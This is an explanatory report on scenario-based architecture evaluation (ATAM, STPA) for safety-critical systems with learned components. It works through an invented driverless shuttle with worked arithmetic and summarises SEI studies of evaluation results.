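# Finding hazards early in the architecture of systems with learned components

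## What does it mean to look for hazards in a design?

A system's architecture consists of its parts, what each part is responsible for, and how the parts connect. Engineers settle most of it early, usually in diagrams and written descriptions. Software engineers have long held that they can judge much about a system from these before anyone builds it. In an architecture evaluation, reviewers choose concrete situations and work out, part by part, how the system would respond. The best-known procedure is the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

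Such evaluations were developed for software whose behaviour programmers had written down. Many systems now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules. A camera system that recognises pedestrians usually has one. To build it, engineers take a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and let an algorithm adjust those numbers until the network's outputs mostly match the labels on a large set of images. It is an open question how much reviewers can still learn about a system early when the behaviour of one part, or of the whole, does not yet exist in any form they could read.

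### One shuttle, two designs

An invented example is a driverless shuttle that carries passengers, some of them standing, around a campus at 15 km/h and must brake for pedestrians. Its engineers are considering two designs and an addition that could be made to either.

```
Design A:  camera -> pedestrian detector (learned) -> tracker -> planner -> brake controller
Design B:  camera -> one network (learned) -> steering and braking
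Optional:  radar  -> fixed rule -> brakes
```

In design A, the detector marks pedestrians in each camera image. The tracker links marks from successive images into the track of one moving person and throws out marks that flicker and vanish. The planner chooses a path and a speed, and the brake controller turns the chosen speed into brake pressure. Engineers call this a modular architecture because each part has a stated function and interface and can be examined separately. Design A is a much simplified version of the typical self-driving architecture in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies. In that architecture, eight separate vision components feed the modules that fuse their outputs and locate the vehicle, followed by planning and control.

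Design B is an end-to-end system, in which one jointly trained network maps camera images directly to steering and braking. The network does not have to represent pedestrians explicitly at any intermediate step, so much of what reviewers would normally examine is missing.

The optional radar channel has no learned components. If the radar detects an object in the shuttle's path within a set distance, the channel applies the brakes regardless of the camera side's output.

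### Losses, hazards and failures

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the manual for one method of hazard analysis, defines a loss as an outcome that stakeholders will not accept, such as a death, damage to property or a leak of sensitive information. It defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of conditions in the environment. In its example of a nuclear power plant, the loss is deaths downwind, and the hazard is the release of radioactive material, because engineers can control whether the material gets out. They cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the distance to the nearest city.

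For the shuttle, an injured pedestrian and a standing passenger thrown to the floor by a hard stop are both losses. One hazard is that the shuttle is closer to a person in its path than the distance it needs to stop. This does not always lead to harm, because the person may jump clear. "The shuttle is moving" does not count as a hazard, because the shuttle has to move to do its job. "The brakes fail" and "the detector misses a pedestrian" are possible causes of a hazard, not hazards themselves, and Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who start from a list of component failures overlook less obvious causes.

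Their reason is that accidents can happen even when no component fails. They give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft landed. The software relied on sensitive sensors in the legs to detect the landing. Those sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which was expected behaviour, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. A similar accident happened to a Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow in 2012. Its thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, would deploy only if switches registered weight on the wheels, a sensible guard against deployment in the air. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches did not register the weight. The pilots, expecting the reversers to work as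 usual, applied high engine power, and the aircraft accelerated into an embankment.

The Tupolev case also shows how a protection against one hazard can create another. The shuttle's tracker can do the same, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 8 m ahead and the shuttle must stop at least 2 m short of her. Travelling at 15 km/h (4.2 m/s) and braking at 3 m/s², it needs 2.9 m to stop. That leaves 3.1 m, or about 0.75 seconds of travel, for everything that must happen before the brakes take effect. The camera takes ten images a second. The detector meets its specification, which is to find a visible pedestrian in 90% of images. The tracker also meets its specification, which is to ignore anything the detector has not reported in five consecutive images, because a false detection would cause an unnecessary hard stop. The planner and brakes together take 0.2 seconds to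 respond.

Five images take half a second, so the total of 0.7 seconds just fits if the detector finds her in all of the first five. If its misses are independent, the chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In the remaining 41% of cases the shuttle stops late, even though every part meets its specification. The worst of these is a miss in the fifth image, because the count then starts again. Even if the detector finds her in all of the next five images, the shuttle stops about 10 cm from her.

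According to Leveson and Thomas, older methods of safety analysis would have trouble here because they examine components one at a time and then combine the results. That works if components operate independently and behave the same alone as they do together, which suited electromechanical equipment better than it suits software. Road-vehicle engineers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for the risks that arise when a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities. The National Academies committee presents it as the complement to standards concerned with faults. Learned components make the distinction between faults and limited capabilities awkward to apply, because they have an error rate even when nothing has broken down, as with a detector that misses one pedestrian image in ten.

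### Quality attributes and the two meanings of "scenario"

Architects sort requirements into what a system must do and how well it must do it. The second group covers quality attributes, such as safety, speed and ease of change. arc42's *SEI quality model* reproduces the standard textbook definition by Len Bass, Paul Clements and Rick Kazman: a quality attribute is a measurable or testable property that indicates how well a system meets its stakeholders' needs beyond its basic function. Braking for pedestrians is a function of the shuttle. Its quality attributes include how soon it brakes, how often it brakes for nothing and how easily engineers can replace the camera. Designs A and B could have the same function and differ on all three attributes.

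Words like "safe" or "modifiable" mean little in a requirement without a test. In *Understanding Quality Attributes*, their teaching slides for the textbook, Bass, Clements and Kazman therefore write each quality requirement as a six-part scenario. A scenario for the shuttle might read as follows.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of the stimulus | a pedestrian |
| Stimulus | she steps into the road 8 m ahead |
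| Environment | dusk, 15 km/h, passengers standing |
| Artifact (the part of the system concerned) | everything from the camera to the brakes |
| Response | the shuttle brakes to a standstill at no more than 3 m/s² |
| Response measure | it stops at least 2 m short in 99 cases out of 100 |

People who test vehicles use the word "scenario" differently, to mean an operating situation. The National Academies committee describes a development process that starts from a catalogue of these situations, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing or a merge onto an expressway, with variations in the weather and in the other road users present. Engineers use the catalogue to decide what training data to collect, and later to measure how the trained system performs in each situation.

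A quality scenario and a test situation can start from the same event, such as the pedestrian at dusk. A test team puts a finished shuttle, or a simulation of one, in front of a dummy and records where it stops. A reviewer with a quality scenario has no shuttle to test, so she follows the event along the diagram and asks what each part must do, and by when. Some quality scenarios have no counterpart on the road, such as "The operator replaces the camera with a newer model, and the team retrains and rechecks the detector within two weeks." In this report, "quality scenario" always means the six-part statement, while "driving situation" and "test situation" mean the circumstances in which a vehicle is driven or tested.

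### The case for looking early

The usual argument for looking early is that mistakes cost more to correct later. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) estimates the cost of correcting a mistaken requirement in a project on the scale of a large spacecraft or a military aircraft. If the correction costs 1 unit while engineers are still writing requirements, it costs 3 to 8 during design, 7 to 16 during manufacture, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and between 29 and more than 1,500 once the system is in operation. One of the paper's three methods used a hypothetical project, so these figures are partly modelled, and the width of the last range suggests that the cost varies greatly with the error.

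The claim that delay makes issues harder to resolve is doubtful as a general rule for software. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial increase in the effort needed to resolve issues later. They also traced nearly every citation of the effect to one 1981 book and its related works, and found that the data behind much of the older evidence was no longer available to them. They acknowledge that their own sample is limited because all 171 projects used the same development process, a product of the institute that employed two of them. They argue that this process mainly records what a project does and could not have removed the effect by itself.

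The two findings may be less opposed than they look, since a software team in 2014 could revise its code far more easily than a spacecraft team could revise a spacecraft. Menzies and colleagues review an earlier study of a million-line missile defence system, where changes to the design, including the architecture, took about twice the effort of changes made in implementation and testing. That is far less than a thousandfold difference, but it does suggest that structure is harder to change, and the shuttle has hardware to change as well as software. Adding the radar channel to the design takes one more line on the diagram, while adding it to a finished shuttle takes a mounting, wiring, a second input to the brakes and a rule for which input prevails. Learned components add further work, because moving the camera changes every image it takes, and the team may have to collect and label its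 training data again.

Another reason to look for hazards early, separate from the cost curve, is that people tend to discover the hazards they missed through the losses those hazards cause.

Bass and colleagues advise architects to begin analysis before the design is complete, but to expect less accurate results the less there is to examine. Leveson and Thomas start at the concept stage, when analysts can still turn what they find into requirements.

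### What paper can show about a learned part

How much reviewers can examine in a design depends heavily on whether a component is learned. Engineers can reason about an ordinary component from its written specification. The National Academies committee points out that a learned component's specification is in effect its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Before training, engineers don't know the component's error rate and often don't know exactly how it will behave. The committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background, which no reviewer could have learned from a design diagram.

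Reviewers can, however, work out how well the learned part must perform for the design to work. In design A, the shuttle stops in time only if the detector finds the pedestrian in five consecutive images. To meet the target of 99 cases in 100, the detector must therefore succeed in 99.8% of images (the fifth root of 0.99), again assuming independent misses. If the engineers let the tracker act after three consecutive images, there is time for a second attempt when an early image fails, and the required success rate drops to about 99%. However, more phantom detections will get through, which puts standing passengers at greater risk. Reviewers can work all this out before anyone collects images, but they cannot tell from it whether training will produce a detector that good.

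The committee recommends that designers run a trial to get a first estimate of how much data a given accuracy would take. They collect some data, train on it and plot accuracy against the amount of data. This plot, known as a learning curve, is often regular enough to extend to larger amounts of data. The committee describes the choice of target accuracy as a tradeoff between the cost of data, the errors that remain and the cost of dealing with those errors elsewhere in the design.

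Engineers cannot know everything about how a system will behave in use, even after it is fully trained. A vehicle on open roads, for example, will meet objects that were not in its training data. Engineers can add a component to flag such objects and measure how well it handles unfamiliar objects held back from training. But they have to assume that these test objects resemble the ones the vehicle will meet, and they cannot check that before deployment.

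### Two engineering traditions

The committee's first finding is that safety engineers and machine learning researchers must reconcile their different methods, standards and cultures. Thomas Dietterich, a committee member quoted in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), says part of the difference is that machine learning researchers have mostly cared about accuracy in the average case, while safety engineers care about the worst case. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, adds that safety engineers keep a system out of any setting where they can't yet vouch for it, while machine learning researchers want a model that works everywhere.

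To illustrate the gap, the National Academies committee compares the best image classifier it cites, which was right on 97.0% of a standard set of test images, with a common baseline for safety-critical systems with an algorithmic component, an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The comparison is loose because the committee gives no unit for the second figure, and errors per image are not the same as errors per hour of operation. One misread image may also do no harm. Still, a better definition would hardly close a gap of seven orders of magnitude, and the committee does not expect existing machine learning methods alone to close it.

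It proposes relying more on the architecture, so that the system reaches a failure rate that its learned parts cannot reach by themselves. For instance, radar or lidar can take over when recognition from camera images fails. The shuttle's radar channel is an example. Suppose the camera channel fails to react to 3 pedestrians in 100 and the radar channel to 1 in 100. If the two fail independently, both will fail for 3 pedestrians in 10,000, which is a great improvement but still far above one in a billion. The figure could be much worse if the failures are not independent, because both sensors sit behind the same muddy panel or both signals pass through the same brake controller. Engineers can use the diagram to see what the two channels share before building either one.

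## How does a scenario-based architecture evaluation work?

An engineer who studies the shuttle's diagram might or might not notice that the camera and the radar sit behind the same muddy panel. Evaluation methods are meant to make such discoveries depend less on luck. Kazman, Klein and Clements (2000) argue in *ATAM* that set steps and prepared questions make the analysis more effective than an informal discussion among experienced people, and allow others to repeat it.

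### From SAAM to ATAM

ATAM grew out of the Software Architecture Analysis Method (SAAM), which Kazman, Bass and colleagues (1994) tried out on tools for building user interfaces. The makers claimed that their tools were easy to change, but outsiders had trouble checking this because each team described its design in its own vocabulary.

Evaluators using SAAM first list the functions that any system of that kind must perform, and mark on each candidate architecture's diagram which part performs which function. They then choose a quality to judge, pick a few concrete tasks that would test it, and work through each task on each diagram. In the 1994 evaluation of three tools, the quality was ease of change. The two tasks were to replace the toolkit, which is the software that draws windows and buttons, and to add an option to a menu. For each tool, the evaluators worked out which parts would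 have to change and whether the architecture kept the change in one place.

| Tool | Does the architecture help with a new toolkit? | Does it help with a new menu option? |
|---|---|---|
| Serpent | No. The code that shields other parts from the toolkit is not a separate part. | Yes. The change stays inside one component. |
| Chiron | Yes. The part that deals with the toolkit has a defined interface. | Yes, although the description leaves unclear where some of the menu logic belongs. |
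| Garnet | Yes. Three components hide the toolkit from everything else. | No. The menu logic sits in one undivided block of code. |

Serpent would suit a team better than Garnet if the team changed its menus every week and never changed its toolkit, but not if it did the reverse. This is why *SAAM* describes architectures as "neither intrinsically good nor intrinsically bad". Kazman and Pree (2000) make the same point in teaching slides, using the example of software that is easy to modify for a new background colour but hard to modify for a new file format. The 1994 evaluation involved no measurements. It also did not consider other sources of help, such as Serpent's and Garnet's special programming languages, so a "no" in the table does not prove that the change would be difficult.

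SAAM was used mainly to judge ease of change, but a design that is easy to change may be slow or unreliable. *The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method* (Kazman, Klein and colleagues, 1998) presented a successor for examining several quality attributes together. In their 2000 report, Kazman and colleagues describe its nine-step version and warn that engineers who optimise for one attribute alone cannot see what they are giving up in the others.

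### Nine steps and three groups of people

Bass, Clements and Kazman divide the participants into three groups in *Evaluating an Architecture*, the slides for a later textbook. The evaluation team is three to five people from outside the project. The project's decision makers include its manager, often the customer, and always the architect. The stakeholders are everyone else with an interest in the design, such as developers, testers, maintainers and users. A large system may need 12 to 15 stakeholders. For the shuttle, they might include the campus operator, the maintenance crew, the people who will train the detector, and someone to represent pedestrians. Kazman and colleagues suggest adding a safety expert to the evaluation team if the system is safety-critical.

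| Step | What happens | Who attends |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Present the method | The evaluation leader explains the steps and the results to expect. | Evaluators, architects, customer |
| 2. Present the business drivers | The project manager explains the system's purpose, its constraints and the qualities that matter most. | Same |
| 3. Present the architecture | The architect explains the design and the other systems it must work with. | Same |
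| 4. Identify the approaches | The evaluators list the main design ideas, such as a backup for a critical part, without judging them yet. | Same |
| 5. Build the utility tree | The group turns broad qualities into ranked scenarios. | Same |
| 6. Analyse the approaches | The architect traces the top scenarios through the design while the evaluators question her. | Same |
| 7. Brainstorm scenarios | The stakeholders propose scenarios of their own and vote on them. | Everyone |
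| 8. Analyse again | The architect traces the winning new scenarios. | Evaluators, architects, customer |
| 9. Present the results | The evaluators report what they found. | Everyone |

According to Bass and colleagues, the first six steps take a day or two and the last three take two days, with a break of two or three weeks between them. During the break, the architects fill gaps in their documents and the evaluators build rough models. The evaluation team alone spends 20 to 30 person-days on the evaluation. For smaller projects, the project's own organisation can run a light version in four to six hours, although Bass and colleagues concede that it may not probe as deeply.

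Most findings come from steps 6 and 8. If the scenario is the pedestrian who steps out at dusk, the architect points to each component that has to act, from the camera to the brakes. An evaluator asks how long each one takes, what happens if it fails, and how anyone would notice the failure. Many of the questions come from a prepared list for the quality being evaluated. The evaluators also record an answer of "we haven't decided that yet" as a finding.

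Step 7 checks step 5, because the architects and managers who built the tree may have overlooked what other people need. Each participant gets votes equal to 30% of the number of scenarios, rounded up, so 18 scenarios give each person six votes. Participants may put all their votes on one scenario. If a scenario missing from the tree ranks near the top, the architects and the stakeholders disagree about what the system has to do well. Kazman and colleagues treat this disagreement as a possible risk in itself and send the group back to step 4.

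The stakeholders propose scenarios of three kinds. Use case scenarios describe ordinary operation, and growth scenarios describe changes that people expect, such as a second shuttle route. Exploratory scenarios describe extreme changes, even ones nobody has planned, to find where the design stops working. For example, someone might ask what would happen if the campus raised the shuttle's speed from 15 to 30 km/h. Braking at 3 m/s², the shuttle would then need 11.6 m to stop, so it could not stop before reaching a pedestrian 8 m ahead, however good its detector was. The speed limit is therefore part of the safety design, although the diagram does not show it.

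### The utility tree and the wording of scenarios

A utility tree starts from "utility", meaning the overall goodness of the system, and branches first into quality attributes and then into narrower concerns. Its leaves are scenarios. Part of the shuttle's tree might look like this, with invented targets:

```
Utility
  Safety
    People outside:  a pedestrian steps out 8 m ahead;
                     the shuttle stops at least 2 m short        (H,H)
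    People inside:   at most 5 needless hard stops
                     per 1,000 hours of driving                  (H,M)
  Availability:      the camera fails during a trip;
                     the shuttle halts within 5 seconds          (H,L)
  Modifiability:     the operator changes the camera; the team
                     retrains and rechecks within two weeks      (M,H)
```

The first letter rates the scenario's importance to the system's success, and the second rates how difficult the architects expect it to be to achieve. Each is high, medium or low, because Kazman and colleagues found that people could not reliably make finer distinctions. The evaluators begin with scenarios marked (H,H) and may never reach those at the bottom of the list.

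The people who know the design assign the second letter by judgement, and their judgement is weak for a learned component. An architect can usually estimate how hard it will be to make a controller respond within 0.2 seconds, but she has much less idea how hard it will be to train a detector that works at dusk. She may rank the detector scenario as easy, which would keep it off the agenda.

In the 2000 report, a scenario had to make clear the stimulus, the environment and a measurable or observable response. The six-part form shown earlier for the shuttle adds the source of the stimulus and the artifact, and lists the measure separately. This detail prevents people from agreeing on a sentence that they understand differently. A reviewer can trace a scenario whose artifact is "the detector" without ever reaching the tracker, where waiting for five consecutive images takes half a second. She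 has to include the tracker if the artifact is "everything from the camera to the brakes". The measure is there for the same reason, because "stops in time" could mean 99 cases in 100 to one person and every case to another. Bass and colleagues have one evaluator write the scenarios on a board and halt the discussion until the group has agreed on the exact words.

### Risks, sensitivity points and tradeoff points

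During the analysis the evaluators keep lists of what they find, under headings that the 2000 report defines.

An architectural risk is an important design decision that the architects have not made, or have made without fully understanding its consequences. One of the report's examples is a team that has not decided how its processor will share time between tasks. This differs from the usual safety sense of risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and from a hazard, which is a state of the running system. One architectural risk for the shuttle is that nobody has decided whether the radar can override the planner. This may lead to a hazard, but someone still has to work out which one.

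A sensitivity point is a design parameter that strongly affects some measurable quality of the system. Kazman and colleagues give the example of a communication channel, whose capacity may heavily affect how much data the whole system can handle and whose reliability may heavily affect the system's availability.

A tradeoff point is a parameter to which several qualities are sensitive in different ways. If running the channel faster lets the system handle more data but makes the channel less reliable, the channel's speed is a tradeoff point. The number of consecutive images that the shuttle's tracker waits for is another, because a longer wait causes fewer needless stops but more late ones.

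By the end of the evaluation, the team has to classify every sensitivity point and tradeoff point as a risk or a "non-risk", a decision that looks sound under stated assumptions. The report's example of a non-risk is a one-second deadline that seems reasonable if messages arrive once a second, take less than 30 milliseconds to process, and compete with only one more urgent task. If any of those assumptions changes, someone has to justify the decision again. This matters more when a component is learned, because each retraining can change its error rate without changing the architecture diagram.

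In the later version of the method, the evaluators also group the risks into themes and match each theme to the business goals it threatens. They may suggest remedies, but Kazman and colleagues do not count this as part of the method, which is meant to locate the risks.

### A worked evaluation: the Battlefield Control System

The 2000 report illustrates the method with an evaluation of the Battlefield Control System (BCS), software that army battalions were to use to direct their troops. The evaluation was real, although Kazman and colleagues changed some details to protect the client. One computer, the Commander, acts as the server for up to 25 others, the Soldiers. They all share a 9,600-bit-per-second radio channel, and only one of them can transmit at a time. If the Commander fails, a designated backup Soldier takes over, but the design has no way to appoint another backup after that.

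The contractor brought two pages of diagrams that did not correspond rigorously to the software. The evaluators could not trace a single scenario through them, so they spent the first meeting drawing up questions, such as how the software would notice a failed component and how much data the computers would exchange. They based the evaluation on the answers the contractor gave over the following weeks. Kazman and colleagues say that such thin documentation is typical and is the biggest obstacle to an evaluation.

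At that first meeting the contractor was thinking about ease of change, because it expected the message formats to change many times. It proposed no scenario about speed or about failures. The utility tree brought both in, and the evaluators then asked how long a Soldier would need to take over from the Commander. It would have to collect the following data by radio:

| Data | Amount (thousands of bits) | Time at 9,600 bits per second |
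|---|---|---|
| Mission plans | 280 | 29 s |
| Updates on the environment | 66 | 7 s |
| Orders already issued | 18 from each of 24 Soldiers | 45 s |
| Locations and status | 12 from each of 24 Soldiers | 30 s |
| Inventories | 42 from each of 24 Soldiers | 105 s |
| **Total** | **2,074** | **216 s** |

Nobody could use the radio for anything else for more than three and a half minutes. The requirements, which the client had frozen and made public over two years before, set no limit on this time, so the evaluators used the 300-second limit for starting up the system instead. In their rough model, the radio affected speed far more than anything else, including database updates and targeting calculations. The client had already set the radio's speed, so the architects could control only how much data they sent over it.

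The evaluators then considered the number of backups. More backups would let the system survive more failures. Some could be "acknowledging" backups, which confirm what they receive and request lost messages again, so they can take over quickly. Others could be "passive" backups, which only receive messages and gradually fall out of date. Updating each backup would take about 100 bits per second, or 1% of the channel, and the acknowledging ones would add confirmations and repeated messages. The number of each kind was therefore a tradeoff point between availability and speed.

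The analysis also exposed a weakness nobody had been looking for. The Commander and its only backup exchanged far more data than any other pair of computers, so an enemy could identify them from the pattern of radio traffic without decrypting it, then disable the system with two accurate hits. Extra backups would hide the pattern. Kazman and colleagues say they found the weakness only because they were examining several quality attributes at once.

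The report's estimate that adding ten Soldiers would take about 90 extra seconds, breaking the 300-second limit, is wrong. By its own figures, each Soldier adds 72,000 bits, or 7.5 seconds, so ten add 75 seconds and bring the total to 291 seconds, just inside the limit. Doubling the number of missions alone adds 29 seconds, which also keeps the total within the limit. Both changes together exceed it, bringing the total to 320 seconds.

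The 15-second error could spoil a precise prediction, but it does little damage to the findings, because the switchover still depends on the radio and still gets slower with every Soldier. Kazman and colleagues claim this kind of result for ATAM, in which "success is achieved by identifying trends". They want to know which decisions strongly affect a quality, so that engineers can model those decisions properly later. They do not try to predict precisely how a system will perform, because they think there is too little information to do so this early.

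Afterwards the contractor received three options for adding backups. Kazman and colleagues do not say which one it chose, so the example is evidence that the evaluation found serious problems, but not that it improved the finished system. The client's managers called the improved documentation a major success before they heard any findings. The case was also small, and *A Case Study in Applying the ATAM*, a later book chapter, calls it "the first simple case study" before turning to a fuller one at NASA.

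### A safety scenario for the shuttle

The 2000 report has ready-made questions for performance, ease of change and availability, but not for safety. Bass, Clements and Kazman (2021), in *Software Architecture in Practice*, give safety its own chapter. The older questions on availability are still useful for the shuttle, because several of them concern redundancy, the use of more than one component for the same job. Suppose the team adds the radar channel to design A and writes this quality scenario:

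| Part | Shuttle with camera and radar |
|---|---|
| Source | a pedestrian |
| Stimulus | she steps into the shuttle's path 8 m ahead |
| Environment | dusk, 15 km/h, passengers standing |
| Artifact | the camera side, the radar channel and the brakes |
| Response | the shuttle stops at least 2 m short of her |
| Response measure | it fails to do so in at most 1 encounter in 50,000, and makes at most 5 needless hard stops per 1,000 hours |

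All the figures below are invented, and they assume a far better detector than the earlier examples did. The detector misses 1 pedestrian encounter in 1,000, where a miss means it does not trigger the brakes in time. The radar channel misses 1 in 100. The brakes come on if either channel triggers them, and for simplicity the brakes always work.

The architect traces the scenario and points out that a collision requires both channels to miss. If their misses are independent, both miss in 1/1,000 × 1/100 of encounters, or 1 in 100,000, which is half the rate the target allows.

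An evaluator then asks what could make both channels miss the same person. The architect might reply that a camera and a radar are different kinds of sensor. A similar argument appears in the 2000 report, in a sample record about a switch with a backup processor, where different hardware and a different operating system are supposed to rule out a common failure. Different sensors are not enough for the shuttle, because something outside the equipment may affect both channels. Heavy rain can weaken both signals, and a parked van can half hide a child from both sensors.

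Suppose the radar misses a tenth of the encounters that the detector misses, instead of a hundredth. The two channels now miss 1/1,000 × 1/10 of encounters together, or 1 in 10,000, which is five times the target rate. The radar's overall miss rate can still be 1 in 100, so each component still meets its specification, and only the overlap between their misses has changed.

The second half of the response measure concerns the passengers. Without the radar, the shuttle brakes hard unnecessarily 2 times per 1,000 hours. If the radar adds 10 false alarms, perhaps from metal litter or a signpost on a bend, the total rises to 12, or slightly less if some of the false alarms coincide. The team could avoid this increase by requiring both channels to agree before the shuttle brakes, but then a miss by either one would be enough to cause a collision.

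| Rule for braking | Missed encounters | Needless hard stops per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Camera side only | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| Either channel triggers, misses independent | 1 in 100,000 | up to 12 |
| Either channel triggers, radar shares a tenth of the detector's misses | 1 in 10,000 | up to 12 |
| Both channels must trigger | about 1 in 90 | at most 2 |

The rule for combining the channels is therefore a tradeoff point. The distance at which the radar triggers is another, since a shorter distance would cause fewer false alarms but leave less room to stop. Both set the safety of pedestrians against the safety of standing passengers. Evaluators could easily overlook this conflict if the utility tree had a single leaf labelled "safety", which is a good reason to give people outside and inside the shuttle separate branches.

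None of the rules in the table meets both targets, however much the radar's misses overlap with the detector's, so the team already knows from the workshop that it must reduce the radar's false alarms or accept more hard stops. The system can meet the pedestrian target of 1 in 50,000 only if the radar misses at most 1 in 50 of the pedestrians that the detector misses. The evaluators can record the reliance on radar as an architectural risk and name this shared-miss rate as the quantity to measure, but they can't tell from the diagram whether it will be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10.

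Measuring the shared miss rate would take a lot of driving. The team would have to record both sensors and check what the radar did each time the detector missed someone. To be 95% confident that the radar also misses fewer than 1 in 50 of those people, the team would need about 150 detector misses, none of them shared by the radar. At 1 miss per 1,000 encounters, that means 150,000 encounters, or about four years for a shuttle that has 100 a day. Staged tests in rain or behind parked vans would produce misses faster, but the team would then have to find out how often those conditions occur on the campus. The team also cannot start until it has a trained detector, because training determines which pedestrians the detector misses, and retraining may change which ones.

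## How good are these evaluations at finding safety problems?

The shuttle example made the task easy because its quality scenario began with a pedestrian in danger. In a real evaluation, the participants propose the scenarios, and reviewers may never examine a danger that no scenario includes. Most of the evidence on what participants propose and what evaluators find comes from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which kept the reports of its own evaluations.

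### How often safety comes up

*Making Practical Use of Quality Attribute Information* (Ozkaya, Bass and colleagues, 2008) examined the utility trees from 24 evaluations that the SEI led between 1999 and 2007. The systems included avionics, transport and combat systems, and the trees contained 1,072 scenarios. The table shows how many of these the participants placed under some of the main quality attributes.

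| Quality attribute | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Modifiability | 14.1% |
| Performance | 13.6% |
| Usability | 11.4% |
| Security | 7.3% |
| Availability | 6.8% |
| Reliability | 5.7% |
| Safety | 1.1% |

Safety's share amounts to about 12 scenarios, or one for every two evaluations, even though failures in aircraft and combat systems can kill people.

The participants probably thought about safety more often than this. They chose their own names for the qualities, 49 in total, and Ozkaya and colleagues found that the names were a poor guide to what the scenarios were about. For example, about half the scenarios labelled "flexibility" concerned changes to the software, while the rest concerned its ability to cope with different conditions of use. Some safety concerns may be labelled availability, where participants asked how a system would contain a failure or keep working at a reduced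 level. Others may be labelled performance. The paper's worked example is a building control system that alerts people to life-critical situations, and anyone who asks how quickly that alert must arrive will probably write a performance scenario.

The label still matters because participants rank scenarios against each other. If someone files a late brake command under performance, participants may weigh it against a slow screen when deciding what to examine.

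### What the evaluators found

*Risk Themes Discovered Through Architecture Evaluations* (Bass, Nord and colleagues, 2006) studied the results of evaluations instead of the scenarios, using the final reports of 18 SEI evaluations dated 2000 to 2005. Twelve of the systems were for the US Department of Defense, two for another government agency and four for commercial organisations. Many of them are probably also among Ozkaya's 24. In each report the evaluators had grouped the architectural risks into a few themes, for a total of 99 across the 18 reports.

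Bass and colleagues wrote each theme on a card and grouped the cards that seemed to belong together, without fixing categories beforehand. They repeated the grouping three times to check that it was stable. They ended up with 15 categories and put 22 of the themes in more than one.

| Group | Categories | An issue from this group |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | availability, performance, security, modifiability, integration | The system has a single point of failure. |
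| Process | process and tools, requirements, allocation of functions, documentation | Stakeholders disagree about how people will use the system. |
| Organisation | big picture, unrecognised needs, product lines, awareness, scope, coordination | The project relies on many new technologies. |

Performance themes came up in 13 of the 18 evaluations. Three other categories came up in more than half: uncertain or changing requirements, "unrecognised needs" (something important the developers had failed to consider), and "awareness" (work the organisation had not planned for, such as training its developers).

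Safety is not among the 15 categories, although it was one of the headings under which Bass and colleagues sorted the systems' goals. The makeup of the evaluation teams may be one reason. Bass and colleagues suggest that performance came up so often partly because the teams frequently included performance experts, who tended to look for problems in their own field. If so, a team without a safety expert, which ATAM allows, would tend to find fewer safety problems.

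Boeing's experience suggests that ATAM evaluations can produce findings about safety. The company was involved in eight evaluations and sorted the 28 resulting risk themes into its own categories. Most of these match the SEI's categories, but Boeing's also include safety and usability. The comparison of the two lists doesn't include the number of themes in each category, so it is unclear whether safety accounted for one of Boeing's themes or many.

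The SEI evaluators may also have found hazards without calling them hazards. Bass and colleagues quote one theme about an operating system that could not keep programs out of each other's memory. The developers would have to build that protection themselves, with a risk that tasks would overrun their time and that faults would spread between programs. Either could be dangerous in a system that controls brakes. But the theme does not mention harm, so readers would have to infer the danger.

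Some hazards would not easily fit any of the 15 categories. A shuttle that brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there and throws a passenger to the floor has not missed a deadline or broken down, so it could pass every performance and availability scenario while this kept happening.

### More gaps than wrong decisions

Bass and colleagues also classified the 99 risk themes by how they arose. They traced 25 to a questionable decision and 57 to a gap, meaning something that nobody had decided or investigated. The other 17 fitted neither category or were too vague to classify. Two people sorted the themes independently and agreed closely, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Boeing applied the same rules to its 28 themes and counted 16 gaps, 11 questionable decisions and one theme that was neither.

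For the shuttle, putting the camera and the radar behind the same panel would be a questionable decision. If nobody has settled whether the radar can override the planner, that is a gap. Evaluators are well placed to find gaps because they can notice that a question has no answer even when they know much less about the system than its architects.

Some gaps are unavoidable with a learned component because nobody knows its error rate before training. Recording such a gap as a risk achieves little unless the evaluators also work out what error rate the rest of the design can tolerate.

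### Goals and domains did not predict the risks

Bass and colleagues looked for a link between a system's purpose and its risks but did not find one. Such a link would have let a team start from a list of the usual risks for each purpose. Their first comparison was between systems that had performance as a stated goal and systems that did not.

| | Performance was a stated goal | Performance was not a stated goal |
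|---|---|---|
| Evaluators found performance risks | 8 systems | 5 systems |
| Evaluators found none | 2 systems | 3 systems |

The study found a correlation of 0.19 and interprets it as no relationship. That conclusion is too firm because, with only 18 systems, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.6, by the usual approximation. The study tested only this one pair, because testing many pairs would be likely to turn up a relationship by chance, so it has no corresponding result for safety goals.

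Systems of the same type had few risks in common. The three avionics systems shared only one risk category, the four command-and-control systems shared none, and two embedded control systems shared four. These groups are very small, but they don't support the idea that a shuttle team could copy its list of risks from an earlier vehicle project.

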